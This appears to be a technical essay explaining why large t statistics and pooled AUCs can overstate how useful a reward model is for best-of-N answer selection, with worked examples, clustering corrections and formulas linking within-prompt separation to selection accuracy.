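# Statistical significance and practical usefulness in evaluating reward models for best-of-N selection

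## What a t statistic between correct and incorrect rewards measures

A reward model is a learned function that gives each answer from a language model a score meant to reflect its quality. One use for it is best-of-N selection. The language model, called the generator, writes N candidate answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. One way to check a reward model is to test whether correct answers score higher than incorrect ones on average. A reward model can pass that test with a very large t statistic and still pick answers that are hardly better than a random candidate.

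A two-sample t test compares two averages. To run one on a reward model, an evaluator pools the candidates from every prompt, splits the pool by whether the final answer was right, and takes the mean reward of each part. The null hypothesis is that correct and incorrect candidates have the same mean reward. The statistic is the observed gap divided by its standard error, which is roughly how far the gap would wobble if somebody drew the sample again:

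t = (M₁ − M₀) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

M₁ and M₀ are the mean rewards of the correct and incorrect candidates, n₁ and n₀ are their numbers, and s is the standard deviation the two groups share. (Welch's version of the test lets the two spreads differ; nothing below turns on that.) The effect size d is (M₁ − M₀)/s, the same gap in units of spread. Substituting d and tidying the square root gives

t = d × √(n₁n₀ / (n₁ + n₀))

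The t statistic is the product of two unrelated quantities, the effect size d and √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of candidates and p is the share that are correct. The effect size depends on the reward model, the generator and the kind of prompt. Apart from sampling noise, using four times as many candidates doubles t and leaves d unchanged. Unless d is exactly zero, t can grow without limit as n increases.

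### From effect size to ranking

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it helps to turn d into a statement about order. Pooled AUC is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random incorrect one, with all prompts mixed together. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation s. The difference between one correct score and one incorrect score is then also normal, with mean d × s and standard deviation √2 × s. The chance that this difference is above zero is

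AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of zero gives 0.5, a coin flip.

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, has 1,319 test prompts. Sampling 16 candidates per prompt gives 21,104 scores. If 70% of the candidates are correct, the square-root factor is about 66.6. An effect size of 0.1 then gives a t of about 6.7, with a p-value far below any threshold in use, and an AUC of 0.53. An effect size of 0.5 gives a t of about 33 and an AUC of 0.64. An effect size of 0.03 is the smallest that reaches the usual 5% level with this many scores, and at that size a correct candidate outscores an incorrect one 50.8% of the time.

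The normal assumption can fail. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) replaced their reward model's training loss with a Wasserstein loss and got heavy-tailed rewards. A few extreme scores can change a mean and a standard deviation substantially without changing many rankings. Applying the same increasing function to every score, such as converting log-odds to probabilities, can also change d and t, but it leaves the AUC unchanged. When an AUC computed directly from the scores has been reported, it is therefore better than one converted from d.

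In the first version of that paper, Fanconi and colleagues trained a reward model for each of four generators from expert reasoning traces, which are worked solutions. They then reranked 16 candidates for each GSM8K prompt by reward and kept the best one. For the two Qwen2.5 generators, correct answers scored significantly higher than incorrect ones, but reranking brought no significant gain in accuracy. It did help the two Llama generators. The paper reports correlations between reward and correctness, and these convert to effect sizes as well. For a yes/no label with a share p of correct answers, a correlation r corresponds to

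d = r / √((1 − r²) × p × (1 − p))

and t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)). The table uses the discounted mean reward, a weighted average of the rewards for an answer's individual tokens, since that was the score by which Fanconi and colleagues ranked candidates. It takes p from the pass@1 they report for each generator, which is the chance that one randomly drawn candidate is correct, averaged over prompts. It also assumes that the correlations cover all 21,104 candidates, which is a guess.

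| Generator | Share correct | r | d | t | Pooled AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 27 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 33 | 0.64 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 46 | 0.67 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 60 | 0.73 |

Without the discount, the correlations are 0.14, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.33 in the same order, and the AUC for Qwen2.5-3B drops to 0.58. Every t in the table is very large, but the AUCs are modest. The two lowest AUCs belong to the Qwen2.5 models, for which selection brought no significant gain. This is the expected direction, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.67 is much too small to explain the lack of gain on its own.

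A later version of the paper reports a larger statistic, t = 87.43 with p < 0.001, for a reward model built on Qwen3-4B and tested on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of harder questions across many subjects. It doesn't report how many traces were correct and how many were incorrect, so readers can't calculate d from t. If half the traces were correct, a t of 87.43 would correspond to a d of 1.75 with 10,000 scores, 0.55 with 100,000 or 0.17 with a million. The corresponding AUCs are 0.89, 0.65 and 0.55.

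This can be narrowed down using other figures in the same paper. Best-of-16 accuracy for that model is 62.2%, with a 95% interval of 2.4 points either side, which is about what 1,570 prompts would produce. With 16 candidates each, that makes about 25,000 candidates, which implies a d near 1.1 and an AUC near 78%. Fanconi and colleagues report an AUC of 84.2%. Some mismatch is unsurprising because the back-calculation assumes normal scores, but both figures indicate a large separation, and reranking added 8.7 points there. On the same benchmark, their densely supervised reward for Qwen2.5-7B has an AUC of 60.2%, which corresponds to a d of about 0.37. Its t would still be near 29 on a pool of 25,000, so "p < 0.001" alone would not distinguish the two reward models.

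### Significance and prediction in other fields

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified model, of a data summary at least as extreme as the one observed. Its fifth principle, which statisticians had been stressing for decades, is that neither a p-value nor statistical significance measures how big an effect is or how much a result matters. With enough data or precise enough measurement, even a tiny effect will produce a small p-value, while a large effect in a small or noisy sample can produce an unimpressive one.

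*Too Big to Fail* (Lin, Lucas and Shmueli, 2013) applies this warning to very large samples. It reviews information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000 observations, and finds that many papers supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. A single GSM8K run with 16 candidates per prompt also exceeds 10,000 observations, and the claim "correct answers score higher, p < 0.001" likewise reports only a direction and a low p-value.

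Even a solid association can be a poor basis for judging individual cases, so sample size is only part of the problem. Geneticists found that variants with highly significant links to disease were of little use for predicting who would fall ill. Lo and colleagues (2015) started from this problem in *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* and argued, partly through simulations, that higher significance does not automatically bring stronger prediction. *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine* (2020) describes the same tension between methods for inferring group differences and methods for forecasting one person's future.

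The most useful numbers come from medical testing. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio in Gauging the Performance* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) examines the odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive marker among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A yes/no marker with an odds ratio of 3, which epidemiologists tend to regard as strong, catches only about 25% of the sick if it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. To catch 80% of the sick, it has to flag almost 60% of the healthy. Much larger odds ratios help less than one might hope. For a yes/no marker set to catch 80% of cases, *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* (2009) gives an AUC of 0.54 at an odds ratio of 1.5, 0.76 at 10 and 0.86 at 50.

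Pepe and colleagues also treated continuous markers, which are mathematically the same as reward scores. They assumed normal distributions with equal spread and measured the odds ratio over a step of two standard deviations. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio is then 2d, so an odds ratio of 3 means a d of 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65. That falls between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B in the table above. They concluded that no threshold would make a marker with an odds ratio of 3 adequate for classifying individuals, and they thought anything below an odds ratio of 16 (a d of 1.39, an AUC of 0.84) looked very inaccurate.

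The verdict applies only partly to best-of-N. A screening test has to decide about each person against a fixed threshold, whereas best-of-N has the easier job of returning one good candidate out of several, so a weak signal might help more there. Their example of adding a second marker to an existing one is a closer parallel. In data on pancreatic cancer, the marker CA-125 had an odds ratio of 2.54 (p = 0.002) after adjustment for another marker, CA-19-9. CA-125 therefore carried real information, but adding it to CA-19-9 raised the share of cancers detected only from 68% to 71% at a 5% false positive rate.

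### Candidates for one prompt are not independent

According to the ASA statement, a small p-value counts against the null hypothesis or against the assumptions behind the calculation. The ordinary t test assumes that all observations are independent, but 16 candidates for one prompt are not, because they answer the same question. If the question is easy, most of them are right, and if its wording happens to suit the reward model, most of them score high. A sixteenth candidate for the same prompt therefore adds much less information than a first candidate for a new one.

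The standard correction starts from the variance of a single mean. Take m candidates for each prompt, and let ρ (the intraclass correlation) be the correlation between two candidates for the same prompt. The variance of the overall mean is then larger than the independent calculation gives, by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Accuracy is such a mean, so published intervals give a rough estimate of ρ. For one Qwen2.5-7B generator on GSM8K, Fanconi and colleagues report a pass@1 of 85.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points. If the 21,104 answers were independent, the margin would be about 0.5 points. The reported margin is a little over 3 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives about 10, and solving 1 + 15ρ = 10 gives a ρ of 0.6 for correctness. For estimating accuracy, the 21,104 answers are therefore about as informative as 2,100 independent ones.

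A t test compares two means, and the formula applies to that comparison only if the label is constant within a prompt, so that all 16 candidates are right or all 16 are wrong. In that case, with a ρ of 0.5 for the scores, the design effect is 8.5 and t is divided by its square root, 2.9. The t of 6.7 from the worked example becomes 2.3, and the t of 33 becomes 11. Extra candidates also add little, since going from 16 to 64 per prompt doubles the naive t but raises the corrected one by only about 2%.

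Most prompts of middling difficulty break the condition, because they have both right and wrong candidates. Whatever lifts all the scores for such a prompt lifts both groups, and part of it cancels in the difference. With equal numbers of candidates per prompt, the factor becomes approximately

1 + (m − 1) × ρ(score) × ρ(label)

where ρ(score) is the intraclass correlation of the scores once each group's mean is subtracted, and ρ(label) is that of correctness. Taking 0.5 for the scores and the 0.6 just estimated for correctness gives 5.5, and the t of 33 falls to about 14. If every prompt had exactly the same share of correct candidates, ρ(label) would be slightly negative and the factor would drop to 1 − ρ(score). The naive test would then be too cautious.

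No single ρ fits every prompt, because the number of correct candidates ranges from 0 to 16 and the spread of scores also varies. Two methods avoid choosing one by treating the prompt as the unit of evidence. Cluster-robust standard errors add up the deviations of all the candidates for a prompt before squaring, so the total includes any deviation they share. The bootstrap version draws whole prompts at random with replacement, keeps all 16 candidates for each, and recomputes the gap (or d, or the AUC). After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

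The AUC of 84.2% from the later version has an interval from 83.7% to 84.7%, about as narrow as 25,000 independent scores would give. This suggests that the interval comes from resampling single traces, though rounding makes it hard to be sure. If it does, the interval is probably too narrow.

Dependence is the smaller problem. Neither correlation can exceed 1, so with 16 candidates per prompt the formula can divide t by 4 at most. That would reduce the t of 87.43 to about 22 and the smallest t in the table above to about 7. The separations would remain statistically significant under any reasonable correction. The AUC and d measure how large they are.

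### What the test does establish

With prompt-level standard errors, a significant t shows that the mean rewards of correct and incorrect candidates differ by more than sampling noise would explain, and its sign shows which mean is higher. The test is a sensible first check because learned rewards are sometimes noise or reversed, and a promising gap on 50 prompts can easily be luck. A failed test on 50 prompts does not show that the reward is useless, because a d of 0.5 could miss significance at that sample size.

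The test does not show where the difference comes from. In the first version's results for Llama3.2-3B, which has the largest d in the table, the reward correlated 0.38 with correctness and 0.39 with whether the answer was an integer. Some of the difference may therefore come from the reward model detecting malformed answers, which a simple format check could do as well. Prompt difficulty may also contribute. A reward model that scores answers to easy questions higher will separate right answers from wrong ones across the pool, even if it cannot rank two answers to the same question.

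## Separation between prompts and separation within a prompt

Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. In their GSM8K experiment, Fanconi and colleagues reranked the candidates for each prompt separately. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt would change the pooled means, the t statistic and the pooled AUC, but best-of-16 would still return the same answers.

### How few pairs share a prompt

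The pooled AUC and the difference M₁ − M₀ in the t test are both averages over every pairing of a correct candidate with an incorrect one. (In the AUC, a tied pair counts as half a win.) Some pairs come from a single prompt and the rest cross from one prompt to another. Let λ be the share that come from a single prompt. An overall average is the weighted average of its parts, so

pooled AUC = λ × within-prompt AUC + (1 − λ) × between-prompt AUC

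This identity appears in two papers about other signals of correctness, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, and by Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*. How much the within-prompt term matters depends on λ. A prompt with k correct candidates out of m supplies k × (m − k) same-prompt pairs. Adding these up over P prompts and dividing by the total number of pairs gives approximately

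λ = (1 − ρ) × (m − 1) / (m × P)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation of correctness. For GSM8K, with 1,319 prompts, 16 candidates each and the ρ of 0.6 estimated earlier, λ is about 0.0003. Only three pairs in 10,000 are comparisons that best-of-N could ever make. Sampling more candidates barely changes this, because (m − 1)/m is already 0.94 at 16 and cannot exceed 1, and adding prompts makes λ smaller still. With one candidate per prompt λ is zero, and, as Bulut points out, a pooled AUC then cannot by itself show any ability to tell apart two attempts at the same problem.

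A tiny λ does not mean that pooled AUC is unrelated to ranking within prompts. If a reward model adds a bonus to correct answers, the bonus also lifts them above incorrect answers to other questions. Cross-prompt comparisons mix that bonus with whatever else differs between the prompts, and the pooled figure doesn't reveal the proportions. For the gap in means, the mixture has a simple form when each prompt has many candidates:

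M₁ − M₀ = ρ × B + (1 − ρ) × W

W is the average score gap between correct and incorrect candidates for the same prompt, with the most weight on prompts that have equal numbers of each. B is the slope of a prompt's mean score against its share of correct answers, so it measures how strongly scores follow difficulty. Best-of-N can benefit only from W, but B has the larger weight when ρ is 0.6.

### A score that measures only difficulty

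Suppose a generator produces 16 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. Each candidate has a 90% chance of being correct on the 500 easy prompts and a 10% chance on the 500 hard ones, so about 8,000 of the 16,000 candidates are correct. The reward model gives every candidate a score of 1 if the prompt is easy and 0 if it is hard, plus independent standard normal noise.

Nine in ten correct candidates come from easy prompts, compared with one in ten incorrect candidates, so their mean scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The variance in each group is 1 from the noise plus 0.9 × 0.1 from the mixture of prompts, so the standard deviation is 1.04. This gives a d of about 0.77 and, with 8,000 candidates in each group, a t of about 48.

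For the AUC, consider where the two members of a pair come from:

- In 81% of pairs, the correct candidate comes from an easy prompt and the incorrect one from a hard prompt. The correct one starts a full point ahead and wins with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76.
- In 18%, both come from prompts of the same kind, and the chance is 0.5.
- In the last 1%, the correct candidate comes from a hard prompt and the incorrect one from an easy prompt, and the chance is 0.24.

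The weighted average is 0.71. Without the noise it would be 0.90. Zhou and colleagues give the noiseless version, with just two questions of ten responses each.

In best-of-16, all the candidates for one prompt have the same starting value and the noise is unrelated to correctness, so the highest-scoring candidate is a random draw. Accuracy stays at 90% on the easy prompts and 10% on the hard ones, or 50% overall, the same as pass@1. The expected selection gain (best-of-N accuracy minus pass@1) is zero for every N. However, pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates is correct, is about 91%, so a perfect selector would add about 41 points.

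Clustering the standard errors by prompt doesn't reveal the problem. It leaves t almost unchanged here, because the pooled difference is real and would appear again on new prompts. The example's correlation between score and correctness is 0.36, higher than three of the four correlations that Fanconi and colleagues reported in their first version. The size of the pooled separation for the two Qwen2.5 models is therefore not evidence that selection should have worked. Reranking did help the Llama models, so some of their separation must lie within prompts.

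### Why reward scores differ between prompts

Reward model scores do reflect how difficult a prompt is, and some researchers use them to measure difficulty. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled ten responses to each of the more than 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, scored them with a public Skywork reward model, and treated a low mean reward as the sign of a hard prompt. To check this, it sorted the prompts into quartiles by mean reward and drew 200 from each. The quartile labels agreed with GPT-4o's judgments of difficulty in more than 85% of cases. Those judgments are only a proxy for how often the generator succeeds, but such high agreement would be unlikely if mean reward had little to do with difficulty.

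Difficulty is probably not the only reason mean rewards differ between prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) examines six reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot responses. A simple regression on an embedding of the prompt, without using the responses, predicts 7% to 31% of the variance in the prompts' mean rewards. Prompt length and the number of conversational turns predict 1% to 24%. Another test pairs responses with prompts they weren't written for. Switching from one wrong prompt to another changes the score about as much as switching to a different response.

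The usual training objective leaves room for such shifts. Many reward models learn from pairs of responses to one prompt, where a person or another model has marked the better response. Training fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Add a constant c(x) to both rewards and it cancels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the point for a single constant added to every score, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves it for shifts that differ from prompt to prompt. The preference data fit equally well whatever the value of c(x). Its value comes from initialisation, regularisation and the way the network generalises across prompts, so it may follow difficulty, or length,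 or nothing recognisable.

A per-prompt constant can also make a good reward model look poor. Suppose a reward model scores correct answers 2 points higher than incorrect ones to the same question, with noise of standard deviation 1. Its within-prompt AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. Adding a constant to each prompt's scores, unrelated to difficulty and with a standard deviation of 5, leaves the rankings within prompts unchanged. Across prompts, however, the standard deviation of the score difference grows to 7.2 and the AUC falls to 0.61. The difficulty-only score has a pooled AUC of 0.71, so anyone choosing by pooled AUC would prefer it to this reward model, even though it is useless for best-of-N selection.

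The Bradley–Terry argument doesn't cover the reward that Fanconi and colleagues used, because they trained it differently. Their reward is the log-odds output of a discriminator, a model that learns to tell expert reasoning traces from the generator's own. For an ideal discriminator, the reward of a whole trace is the logarithm of its probability under the expert divided by its probability under the generator. This training does fix a level for each prompt. Averaged over the generator's traces, the ideal reward equals minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generator from the expert, which is zero where the two write alike and more negative the further the generator strays. Generators plausibly stray furthest on the questions they get wrong. If so, even a perfect discriminator would give hard prompts lower average scores. (The actual rewards are per token and come from small discriminators,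 so this is a guide to the likely direction and no more.)

Neither reranking nor their training step depends on that level. Reranking compares candidates for the same prompt, and the training step subtracts the average reward of the prompt's group before updating the generator. The level affects only statistics that pool rewards across prompts.

### Measurements of both kinds of separation

Several studies from 2026 measured both kinds of separation on the same data. Three tested signals other than reward models, and a fourth tested language models as judges, which are closer to how reward models are used.

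Zhou and colleagues studied token certainty, meaning how strongly a language model favours its top choices for the next token, averaged over a response. They took 512 responses per question from each of five open-weight models, on two years of the AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. One of their measures is the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. On this measure, a correct response scored higher than an incorrect response to the same question 58.3% of the time, and higher than an incorrect response to a different question 80.1% of the time. The pooled AUC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because on average 99.05% of the pairs contained responses to different questions. The different-question figure was higher than the same-question figure in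 all 60 combinations of model, dataset and certainty measure, and in 47 of them the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

Pooling responses across questions can even reverse the direction of a measure's association with correctness. For Gemma 4-26B, an entropy-based measure had a pooled AUC of 0.588 but an AUC of 0.422 among responses to the same question, so picking the most certain response would, if anything, have favoured wrong answers.

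Some of the cross-question advantage comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, because these supply no same-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues checked this with a separate measure of how well mean certainty ranks questions by accuracy. For the logit gap, this measure fell from 0.740 to 0.666 when they kept only questions with mixed outcomes. The mean within-question AUC across questions was 0.615, and the interval for the remaining difference between the two included zero.

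Bulut examined claims that a model's internal states can be used to predict early whether an attempt will succeed. Published probes, which are small classifiers trained on those states, reach AUCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut compared them with the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem, a proxy that uses no information from the attempt itself. On 192,315 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the proxy reached an AUC of 0.873.

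Bulut then reconstructed one of the published probes, using 128 problems from the MATH benchmark with 256 attempts each. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's pooled AUC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The within-problem AUC was also indistinguishable from chance at each of the nine later points, up to 512 tokens. The evidence is limited to one fairly small model and to mathematics.

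The gap is narrower for code in some conditions. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write ten programs per problem and used tests to label each program. They tried to predict the labels without running the programs, using probes, methods that intervene on the model's internal states, and the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct. When they trained a predictor on one programming language and applied it to another, pooled AUCs ran from 0.67 to 0.81 and within-problem AUCs from 0.58 to 0.64. When the language stayed the same, the trained predictors reached within-problem AUCs of 0.69 to 0.78 for one of the two models, gpt-oss-20b. A signal can therefore rank candidates for one problem reasonably well, but evaluators have to measure whether it does.

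In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to grade four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. The grades correlated 0.47 with the reference scores over the whole pool and 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Choosing by grade captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over random choice. Prompt-level agreement explains only part of the gap between the pooled correlation and this result, because the judge also used only about 20 distinct grades and tied on two thirds of the pairs.

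Landesberg repeated the comparison on 512 mathematics prompts with 32 candidates each and right-or-wrong labels. Only 30% of the label variance lay between prompts, and the two correlations were much closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. This is consistent with the formula for the gap in means, in which a smaller ρ puts less weight on difficulty. In a further comparison of five judges on 500 prompts, every judge had a higher correlation over the pool than within prompts. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.87 over the pool and 0.70 within prompts, so a high pooled correlation does not mean that a judge is bad.

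### Measuring what selection can use

The direct remedy is to compute the AUC from same-prompt pairs only. For each prompt with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate, the AUC is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct candidate scores higher, with ties counted as half. The final figure is the average of these values over prompts. It excludes prompts whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect, because no selector can change the result there. This calculation needs no new samples, provided that the candidates used for the pooled figure still have their prompt labels.

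*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested a within-question measure on nine models and four benchmarks. The models rated their own answers using four methods, and the ratings served as weights in a vote among sampled answers. The measure ranged from 52.2% for the weakest method to 62.3% for the strongest, and it ranked the methods in the same order as the amount of computation each saved in weighted voting. The comparison covers only four methods, and weighted voting is not best-of-N, but both procedures depend on telling apart answers to the same question.

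Another remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean score, which removes c(x). Landesberg subtracts the prompt mean from both the scores and the labels, then correlates the results. If an evaluator subtracts it only from the scores and then pools them, the AUC can be badly wrong. For the reward model with the 2-point bonus on the 90% and 10% prompts from the counterexample, the pooled AUC of the centred scores is about 0.67, although the within-prompt AUC is 0.92. On an easy prompt nearly all candidates are correct, so a typical correct one has a centred score just above zero. On a hard prompt a typical incorrect one has a centred score just below zero. Most correct-incorrect pairs in the pool compare two such candidates, whose scores are close together. Regressing score on correctness with a separate intercept for each prompt avoids this error. With standard errors clustered by prompt, the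 regression also gives a t statistic for W, the part of the gap that best-of-N can use.

Averaging over prompts requires a choice of weights. Taubenfeld and colleagues count every same-question pair equally, so with 16 candidates, a prompt with 8 correct answers has a weight of 64 and one with 1 or 15 has a weight of 15. The alternative is to count every mixed prompt once. Zhou and colleagues report both averages, which compare with the pooled AUC for the logit gap as follows.

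| Model | Pooled AUC | Within, pairs equal | Within, questions equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.674 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.846 | 0.642 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.836 | 0.619 | 0.656 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.763 | 0.498 | 0.568 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.684 | 0.526 | 0.529 |

The choice of weights matters most for Gemma 4-26B, where certainty looks worthless with one set and slightly useful with the other. Bulut found something similar in a follow-up analysis of each of the 22 problems. Three had strong early signals, with AUCs between 0.78 and 0.92, but accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. Weighting by failures, as Bulut did in the main test, gives those three problems about 4% of the total weight, whereas equal weighting would give them 14%.

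For best-of-N, weighting prompts equally is the more natural default because benchmark accuracy also counts each prompt once. This is noisier than weighting pairs equally, since a prompt with a single correct candidate gives a very rough AUC. But equal pair weights count those prompts less, even though a good selector would help the most when one right answer sits among 15 wrong ones. Reporting both, along with the AUC for prompts grouped by their share of correct candidates, takes almost no extra work. It also helps to choose the main weighting before looking at the results, as Bulut did.

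## How best-of-N turns separation into accuracy

For a prompt that the generator answers correctly with probability p, best-of-N returns a correct answer when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Majority of the Bests* that this depends on how many correct and incorrect candidates there are and how well the reward model separates them. The number in each group matters because the maximum of many scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a few.

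The first factor works even when the reward model is useless, so a reward model only earns credit for accuracy above p.

Rakhsha and colleagues illustrate both factors with one mathematics question from MMLU-Pro. They drew 1,400 answers from Qwen2.5-3B and scored them with ArmoRM, a public reward model. A single answer was correct 30% of the time. Best-of-N was much more accurate, but it stayed below 80% even for large N because the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped.

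### Two candidates

With N = 2, the arithmetic is short. Both candidates are correct with probability p² and both are incorrect with probability (1 − p)². In these cases the scores make no difference. The remaining probability, 2p(1 − p), belongs to mixed pairs, in which the correct candidate wins with probability A, the within-prompt AUC for that prompt. So

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

and subtracting p leaves the selection gain:

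gain = p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *ROC-n-reroll*. It holds for score distributions of any shape, provided the two candidates are independent draws for the prompt. The gain is zero when A is 0.5 and negative when A is lower.

A perfect selector has an A of 1, so its gain on a prompt is p(1 − p), which equals pass@2 minus pass@1. Over a whole benchmark, the headroom (the most that selection could add) at N = 2 is the mean of p(1 − p). A reward model captures a share of 2A − 1 of this headroom, where A is averaged over prompts with weights p(1 − p).

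Counting every same-prompt pair equally gives the same weights, so at N = 2 the pair-weighted AUC is exactly the right measure to use, rather than the average that counts each prompt once.

A pooled AUC can be badly misleading when used in this identity. In the token-certainty measurements by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had a pooled AUC of 0.866 and a pair-weighted within-prompt AUC of 0.633. Putting the pooled figure into 2A − 1 would suggest that choosing the more certain of two answers captures 73% of the headroom, while the within-prompt figure gives 27%.

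### More than two candidates

For larger N, take any one candidate and ask when it is both correct and the winner. It has to be correct, which has probability p, and every other candidate has to score lower. Let H(y) be the chance that a random candidate for this prompt scores below y, and let g be the density of scores among correct candidates. If the winning score is y, the other N − 1 candidates all fall below it with probability H(y)^(N−1). Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so

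accuracy = N × p × ∫ g(y) × H(y)^(N−1) dy

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula along with a version for tied scores. Dorner and colleagues write the same quantity in terms of the ROC curve. For each possible threshold, this curve plots the share of correct candidates that score above it, T, against the share of incorrect candidates that do so, F. Their version is

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]^(N−1) dF

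with F running from 0 to 1. The expression in square brackets is H again. Two reward models with the same ROC curve for a prompt therefore reach the same accuracy at every N, however different their scales are. The AUC is the area under that curve. It is all that matters at N = 2, but for larger N the shape matters too.

Dorner and colleagues checked the formula on a handful of GSM8K questions. They sampled 1,000 responses per question, had language models rate each from 0 to 10, and estimated the ROC curves from the ratings. The accuracy predicted from these curves closely matched the accuracy of simulated best-of-N. The prediction and the simulation used the same responses, however, so the match confirms the algebra but gives little evidence of how well the formula forecasts from fresh data.

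The table gives accuracy in percent, where d is the effect size within a prompt. It assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect responses to each prompt are normally distributed with equal spread, and that p is 0.7 on every prompt.

| Within-prompt d | AUC | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 73.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 80.9 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
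| Perfect selector | 1.00 | 91.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |

At N = 16, a d of 0.5 adds more than 15 points of accuracy, even though its AUC looks unimpressive. A d of 0.1 adds less than 4 points, although it gave a t of 6.7 in the earlier GSM8K example with 21,104 scores.

When d is small, there is a convenient approximation:

gain ≈ p(1 − p) × d × m

where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The reasoning is that a candidate's chance of being correct rises by about p(1 − p) × d for each standard deviation of score, and the winner sits about m standard deviations above the average. For d = 0.1 and N = 16 this gives 3.7 points, against an exact 3.6. For d = 0.5 it gives 18.5 points, which is 3 too many, because a probability cannot keep rising in a straight line. The approximation also shows why extra candidates bring diminishing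 returns. Going from 16 to 64 raises m only to about 2.3.

At N = 2, a prompt with p = 0.3 gains as much as one with p = 0.7, but this symmetry disappears as N grows. At N = 16 with d = 0.37, the harder prompt gains 14.8 points and the easier one 12.1. Pair weights are therefore inexact at N = 16 and give hard prompts somewhat too little weight.

All these figures assume equal-variance normal scores, for which accuracy approaches 100% as N grows. The MMLU-Pro question that stayed below 80% suggests that real scores can behave differently at the top of the range.

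### Varied difficulty lowers the gain

Real prompts don't all have the same p. The function p(1 − p) peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, so spreading the prompts out around a fixed average makes its mean smaller. The exact relation at N = 2 uses the intraclass correlation of correctness, ρ:

mean of p(1 − p) = (1 − ρ) × p̄ × (1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the average p. With p̄ at 0.7 and every prompt alike, the headroom at N = 2 is 21 points. With a ρ of 0.6, the value estimated earlier for one Qwen2.5-7B generator, it is 8.4 points.

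To see the effect at larger N, suppose the generator always answers 42% of the prompts correctly, never answers another 18% correctly, and has p = 0.7 on the remaining 40%. Pass@1 is still 70% and ρ is exactly 0.6. Selection can only affect the last group, so every gain in the table shrinks to 40% of its size. With a d of 0.5, best-of-16 adds 6.2 points instead of 15.5. Other distributions with the same ρ give somewhat different results at N = 16, but the gain still shrinks.

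Varied difficulty also lowers the ceiling on best-of-N accuracy. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Estimates of the ceiling based on pass@1 alone will usually be too high.

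### Headroom and mixed pools

The selector's choice affects accuracy only when the pool of candidates drawn for a prompt is mixed, with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate. The expected share of mixed pools is the mean of 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ over prompts, where p is the probability that a single candidate is correct. This share grows with N, though prompts with p near 0 or 1 may need a very large N before they are likely to produce a mixed pool.

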